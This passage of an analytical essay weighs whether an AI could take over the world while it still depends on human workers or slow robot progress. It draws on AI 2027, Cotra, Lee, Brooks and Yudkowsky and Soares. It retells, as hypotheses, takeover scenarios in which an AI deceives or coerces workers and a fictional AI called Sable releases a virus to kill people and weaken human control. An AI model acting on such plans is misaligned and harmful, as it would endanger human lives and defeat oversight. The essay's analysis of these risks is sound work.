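AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a group of forecasters, describes a similar process. In 2028, a superintelligence manages special economic zones in America and China. It uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct human workers in every detail of building factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year. The forecasters based this estimate on a car factory, which produces roughly its own weight in cars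 in less than a year, and on plants and insects, which can double in weeks. The car factory is a loose comparison because it makes cars rather than more factories, and its steel and electronics come from elsewhere. Binder's tables address this problem by counting the suppliers.

Actual robot production is far below the scenario's million a month. According to Deloitte, the consultancy, annual sales of industrial robots have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021 and might reach a million by 2030. A million a month would be 24 times the present rate. If production doubled every year, it would take more than four and a half years to grow that much, so the scenario can't reach that rate in 2028 by having robots build robots. It relies on superintelligent management, the conversion of existing factories, as in the Second World War, and large numbers of human workers. The flat sales show that ordinary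 demand for robots is not already producing explosive growth, but they don't refute a forecast about what would happen after superintelligence arrives.

Electricity might be the slowest part. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a new data centre can be running in a year, while the infrastructure to power it could take a decade. Electricity also lags in Binder's more optimistic model, where it takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

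Informed people disagree widely about when AI could do without human workers. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%, gives fifty years as his median, and thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about why humanoid robots aren't yet useful. Cotra suspects that software is the main obstacle, in which case better AI could quickly put thousands of existing bodies to work. Lee puts more weight on the bodies, whose cost, battery life and repairs all have to improve. He said a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week would not be worth buying. He also recalled visiting Starship, whose simple wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well and he thought they would soon be everywhere, but six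 years later they still weren't.

Starship shows that a working machine can take a long time to become common. But it sells a cheap service with thin margins, and a robot that could run a chip factory would attract far more money.

### People who go on working

An AI might not need to be self-sufficient to take over. Rulers have always depended on other people to grow their food. Cotra, who devised the test of self-sufficiency, thinks it plausible that AI systems could keep robust control of the world while people still did key physical tasks. An AI that depended on workers would have a reason not to kill them, but this would protect them much less than being able to give the AI orders.

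The AI could recruit many of those workers simply by paying them. In AI 2027, large numbers of people who have lost their jobs move to the special economic zones for the high salaries. Others might not know whom they were working for. Someone paid to shut a taxi door doesn't ask who sent the request, and a reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, observed that staff at an Amazon warehouse already follow a computer's instructions on what to pick and pack. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

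If an AI depended on human workers, they could strike. AI Impacts argues that winning over everyone with the necessary skills, in many countries, would be much harder than persuading a chosen few. But a strike would be unusually painful, because the power stations that supply the data centres also supply the strikers' homes and hospitals. The workers would also have to agree that they had lost control, and an AI that manages and pays them well might never give them an obvious moment to decide that. Cotra noted that if an AI needed only some hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough. Lee thinks an AI would need far more people than that for a long time.

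Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, address the problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a story about an AI called Sable, which SuperSummary's study guide to the book recounts. To weaken human control without losing the technology it runs on, Sable releases a virus that causes cancers only AI can design treatments for, which lets it choose whom to save. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. Sable later becomes a superintelligence, and about a week of experiments gives it molecule-sized factories that outdo the protein-building machinery of living cells. It uses them to build self-copying molecular machines that make even the robots obsolete.

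This scenario is more careful than one in which everyone drops dead at once, because Sable keeps people alive for as long as it needs them. But the robots have to take over the dead workers' jobs within a couple of years, which Brooks and Lee doubt, and the first molecular factories have to work after about a week of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares would not defend every step, and in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they describe the plot as one of many routes to the same end. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, objected that the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

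An AI that had taken over might also keep human workers. The writer Gregory Stock argues in Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* that a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of humanity because people are so useful. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". According to a student's summary, Dineen (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, they compare humans to horses, which people fed and looked after until engines replaced them. The AI would also have reason to replace its workers because they could switch it off. If Stock is right only about the period before good robots exist, people's usefulness would protect them only during that period, and its length depends on when the condition for a self-sustaining workforce is met.

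People could use that time if they noticed what was happening. Lee doubts that an AI could secretly build an army of robots, because large factories need permits, local officials want to meet the chief executive, and some workers would get suspicious and call the government. AI Impacts thinks people could catch an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they could tell whether it was deceiving them about its aims. Both points count against a secret build-up like Sable's, but they hardly apply to AI 2027 or Binder's forecast, where governments and investors openly pay for the robot factories because they want what the factories make.

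Another of Lee's readers proposed banning robots with human dexterity, partly so that computers would go on needing people to maintain them. Such a ban would preserve by law the dependence on people that roboticists observe, and inspectors could check a robot's hands more easily than its software. It would also sacrifice most of the wealth that Binder describes. Binder expects any ban to fail because a country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years, and "someone would say yes".

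## Did trouble with robots predict slow progress in AI?

How long AI will need human workers depends on how fast the technology improves. In 2014 the roboticist Brooks expected dangerous AI to take centuries. Robots had been slow to learn to see and handle things, and he expected the rest of intelligence to come slowly too. Critics attacked that inference within months, and there are now twelve years of results to compare it with.

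### Ninety-five predictions

Brooks supported his case with *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. It found that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction, among experts and non-experts alike, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. In the essay that Robohub republished, Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess".

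Bostrom suggested that people so often said twenty years because it is soon enough to attract attention but far enough away for several breakthroughs to happen first. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster has left to work, so a bold prediction poses little risk to their reputation.

Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, objected to how Brooks had used it, in a comment that Bensinger quoted in his reply for MIRI. Sotala found it curious that Brooks said everyone was guessing and then, in the next paragraph, confidently put human-level AI too far off to worry about. Sotala himself concluded that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that "we shouldn't be too confident in our predictions in either direction".

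Some invented numbers show what that kind of ignorance implies. Suppose someone believes only that human-level AI will take between 10 and 1,000 years, and thinks it as likely to take 10 to 20 years as 20 to 40 or 40 to 80. The chance that it arrives within t years is then

ln(t / 10) / ln(100)

That gives a 24% chance of arrival within 30 years, a 50% chance within a century, and a 26% chance of arrival after more than 300 years. A different range would give different figures. But someone who really doesn't know the date has to take both early and late arrival seriously, and can't call preparing for early arrival a waste of time.

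One of the findings Brooks relied on, that experts and non-experts make similar forecasts, was also wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Brooks could not have known this in 2014. The correction helps him slightly, because it removes a reason to think that an AI researcher's forecast is worth no more than anyone else's. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the forecasts differ by about a century, so many of them must be wrong, although the whole set might still contain useful information.

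Stuart Armstrong, the study's other author, later examined five famous cases more closely with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, including Kurzweil's predictions, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and Searle's argument that computers cannot understand. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that every type of prediction needs more uncertainty. That advice applies to roboticists who say human-level AI will take centuries as much as to enthusiasts who expect it by 2029.

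### Flight and moonshine

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a typed conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine, around 2029. Bensinger thought Brooks had a good answer to forecasts based on Moore's law, because the ability to design an AI could lag far behind the computing power needed to run one. But Bostrom did not reason as Kurzweil did. He thought even the researchers in the survey Muehlhauser had cited were overconfident, and that a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. He wanted people to prepare because the date was uncertain, so an argument against early dates did not answer his case.

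Brooks had used aviation to show how long progress takes, but Bensinger used it to show how hard it is to predict when progress will come. An educated person in 1850 could look back on a long series of failed flying machines and reasonably doubt that anyone would succeed within 60 years, yet the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Bensinger warned against hindsight, but he thought it would have been unreasonable in 1850 to say that flight was centuries away, because not knowing how to do something is different from knowing that nobody can do it. A forecaster would have needed a very good model of how flight works to tell whether it was 50 years off or 500. Bensinger also allowed that people thinking about AGI might be in the position of someone in 1750.

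Russell used a more dramatic example against Brooks. Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day. Russell wrote on Edge that a discovery can overturn an expert's claim that something is impossible "not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours".

Only the idea of a chain reaction came within hours of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Szilard did not demonstrate a neutron-induced fission reaction in uranium until March 1939, after other scientists had discovered fission, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. The gap between the remark and a working machine was therefore about nine years, still far less than centuries. The case shows that a great scientist can be badly wrong about the future of his own subject, and that a breakthrough can come without visible warning.

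The story cannot show how often this happens, because people retell it for being extraordinary and don't retell the many occasions when an expert dismissed an idea and was right. The same branch of physics also has an example that supports Brooks. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and physicists have been trying to build a practical fusion power station ever since. A forecaster in the 1950s who expected fusion power to arrive as quickly as the fission reactor had would have been wrong by generations.

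### The forecast after twelve years

Brooks's three requirements for a malevolent AI include a direct understanding of the world, and events have surprised him most on this one. The surprise came from large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

In his September 2025 essay on robot hands, Brooks acknowledged that large language models handled language and general questions better than anyone had expected to see soon, with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world". He called the change "head spinning for most researchers, including me", though he added that the models still make things up.

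Brooks traced the expectation of grounding to a 1948 report by Alan Turing, who thought the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace a man part by part and let the result roam the countryside. Turing decided this was too hard with the technology of the day and suggested starting with a brain that had no body, and with subjects such as games, cryptography and mathematics. He doubted that such a machine could learn languages, since that seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. Brooks's 1990 hypothesis that typed input and output are not enough for intelligence belongs to the same tradition.

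People still disagree about how much the models understand. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, writes that they have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected". She then recalls how Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned the word "water". Her teacher spelled it into one of Keller's palms while cool water flowed over her other hand, so Keller connected the word to a sensation from the beginning, whereas a model trained only on text has no sensation to connect it to.

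Brooks (2026) was blunter in his annual review of his forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He wrote that a language model learns which word is likely to come next rather than facts about the world, so it produces something that sounds like an answer. The first time he used ChatGPT, he was adapting a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to a new Apple chip. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions that used functions with plausible names that did not exist.

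Brooks is right about how the models are first trained, but that doesn't settle what they can do. A system can't keep predicting the next line of a correct program without, in effect, getting the program right. In the same review, Brooks praised how quickly coding assistants had improved and said they no longer caused programmers that kind of trouble. He called programming a "high impact, but narrow use field", but "narrow" is an odd description in a discussion of dangerous AI, because software controls banks, power grids and the training of the next AI.

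His requirement for hands has held up much better, because no robot yet has hands as good as a person's. Their lack of dexterity has little to do with breakdowns. Rethink's Sawyer robot, the successor to Baxter, was not dexterous, but one that worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 had run for 35,236 hours when it stopped, or about four years of continuous use.

On understanding people, the answer depends on whether the requirement is the ability to influence them or the understanding itself. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing minds, mostly by writing more and faster, so it can sometimes outdo people at influencing others without the deep understanding that Brooks thought necessary. He still expects that understanding to take a long time. In 2018 he forecast that before 2050 no robot would understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does.

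| Brooks's forecast | Made in | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successfully malevolent AI | 2014 | Most likely centuries | Open |
| AI with the intentionality of a lizard | 2014 | By 2044, with spectacular luck | Open, with no agreed test |
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2018 | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | 2018 | Demonstration from 2023, in use by 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |
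| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | 2018 | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2018 | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands humans as a six-year-old does | 2018 | Not before 2050 | Open |

When asked whether he had seen language models coming, Brooks answered "No and yes". He had correctly predicted that something new and big would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that researchers would already have published the key idea. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind language models, had appeared in June 2017. But Brooks had no idea that the new thing would be language models.

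Brooks graded himself generously on this prediction, because he had forecast something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning. He explains in the same review that they use the same kind of network with many more layers. In 2014 he had warned that deep learning and faster computers would not by themselves produce human-level intelligence. The transformer was a new idea, as he would have expected, but once researchers had it, extra computing power and text took them much further than his essay suggested.

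Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in 2019 that general methods which exploit computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. In a reply published six days later, Brooks said that people still designed the structure of the successful networks, and that the approach needed huge amounts of energy and thousands of people to prepare data. Companies have paid for the energy and labour anyway.

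The failed forecast, about conversation, erred in the other direction. Brooks wanted an agent that remembers its past and talks as if it follows the course of human lives. In his view, a language model remembers only the text in its current input and needs additional memory for events. Some chatbots already saved notes about their users by then, so he must have meant more than recalling a few recent facts.

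The remaining forecasts are hard to use as evidence for either side, because a prediction that something will not happen before 2048 is consistent with it happening in 2049 or in 2500. They do show that Brooks pictures progress as a sequence from lizard to mouse to dog to child. In an undated interview reposted by Afflictor, he put machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs perhaps 50 to 100 years away, and computers with human intelligence "well over 100 years" away. A model that can write a working program but can't find its way around a kitchen doesn't fit this sequence, because it is far ahead of a dog at one task and far behind at the other.

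### From hands to minds

Moravec's paradox describes this kind of unevenness, and it fits the record since 2014 well. AI has advanced fastest in conversation, programming and mathematics, while making a bed in an unfamiliar house is still difficult. In 1990 Brooks drew on the same evolutionary history as Moravec, and he was right that moving and sensing are the hard part. He also concluded that language and expert knowledge would be fairly simple once a machine could move and sense, but AI systems acquired a great deal of both without those abilities.

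This undermines the inference from slow progress on robot hands to slow progress on machine intelligence. Someone who has spent forty years working on robot hands knows better than almost anyone how hard they are to build. But if perception and movement are unusually hard for machines, that experience will make every other ability look further away than it is. A forecaster who wants to know how soon a machine could plan, program or persuade would do better to look at how earlier machines did at those tasks.

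The requirements also combine in a way that makes it important which of them are necessary. If an AI needs all three before it is dangerous, it becomes dangerous when it meets the last one:

T = max(T_world, T_hands, T_people)

Suppose that AI understands the world well enough for a takeover by 2035 and people well enough by 2040, but doesn't have superior hands until 2070. These dates are invented. If a takeover requires all three, it becomes possible in 2070. If AI can do without hands of its own, for example by hiring people, a takeover becomes possible in 2040, however slowly robotics progresses. Slow progress on hands is therefore reassuring only if we have already established that an AI needs them.

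Moravec's paradox predicts the order in which machines will gain abilities but not when, so it can't show that the remaining mental abilities will come soon. Brooks also thinks machines still lack something essential, an understanding of the world that continues from one day to the next, including what will be the same tomorrow and what is likely to have changed. People and animals acquire this by living in the world with a body. If machines can acquire it only in the same way, a mind capable of running a long campaign against humanity won't be possible until robots improve. This is less likely than it looked in 2014, because language models can already do much that experts thought would require a body.

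### The case for doubt in 2026

Brooks's most recent argument, *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (8 November 2026), hardly mentions robots. It draws its lesson from the history of steam power. Engineers first used steam at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a much more efficient engine could power factories away from fast rivers. By about 1838, steamships could carry enough coal to cross an ocean and still have room for a profitable cargo, and from 1884 steam turbines generated electricity.

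Despite its earlier success, steam lost out to petrol in cars and was no use for aeroplanes or rockets. It still generates much of the world's electricity, and Brooks expects fusion plants to use it too, but from about 1900 it was no longer the best answer to new problems. He thinks the same may happen to neural networks and reinforcement learning, despite their "tremendous success after success". He says "we do not know" when that might happen or how far they will get first.

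This is more careful than "centuries", and very close to what Sotala had told him in 2014. Steam transformed the world several times before it reached its limits, and transport kept getting faster afterwards because other engines took over. The comparison is therefore reassuring only if neural networks reach their limits before they become dangerous and their successor is slow to arrive.

Brooks does expect successors to develop slowly. He writes that all new technologies need decades of sustained work before they are practical, so he wants people to start on the next ones now. Neural networks are a good example. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of a neuron in 1943, Kunihiko Fukushima described the first convolutional network in English in 1979, and deep learning did not dominate computer vision until around 2012. In his January review, Brooks predicted many promising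 alternatives over the next ten years but no clear winner by 2036.

Yet the transformer became famous worldwide less than six years after it was published. The decades count from the first idea, and outsiders can't tell whether the next important idea is still missing or was already published in, say, 2019.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) base their doubts on how current systems perform. Unlike the sceptics of 2014, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily verifiable results, on which they say AI has made rapid progress, and open-ended ones. Proofs and programs can be checked automatically, so developers can let a model attempt a huge number of such problems and reinforce whatever works.

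Research programmes and political strategies can't be graded in a comparable way, because it may take years to find out whether an idea was good. Kapoor and colleagues run long, messy tests of this kind. When they asked whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The team calls these first results and plans to repeat the tests with better models.

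This is a stronger reason for doubt than anything about hands, because it concerns the abilities a takeover would require. No AI can practise taking over the world ten thousand times and learn from its score. But some parts of a takeover are easy to score. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, a trading account shows a profit or a loss, and a charity can count its donations. An AI could become very good at these tasks before it could combine them into a plan that lasts for years, and people could use it to do damage in the meantime.

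Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Anyone who wants to sell a drug has to wait for the trial, but an AI trying to escape human control would have no reason to wait for permission, so such delays protect people only where they can enforce them. Unlike Brooks, who concluded in 2014 that people could relax, Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, so that its safety does not depend on every AI system behaving as its makers intended.
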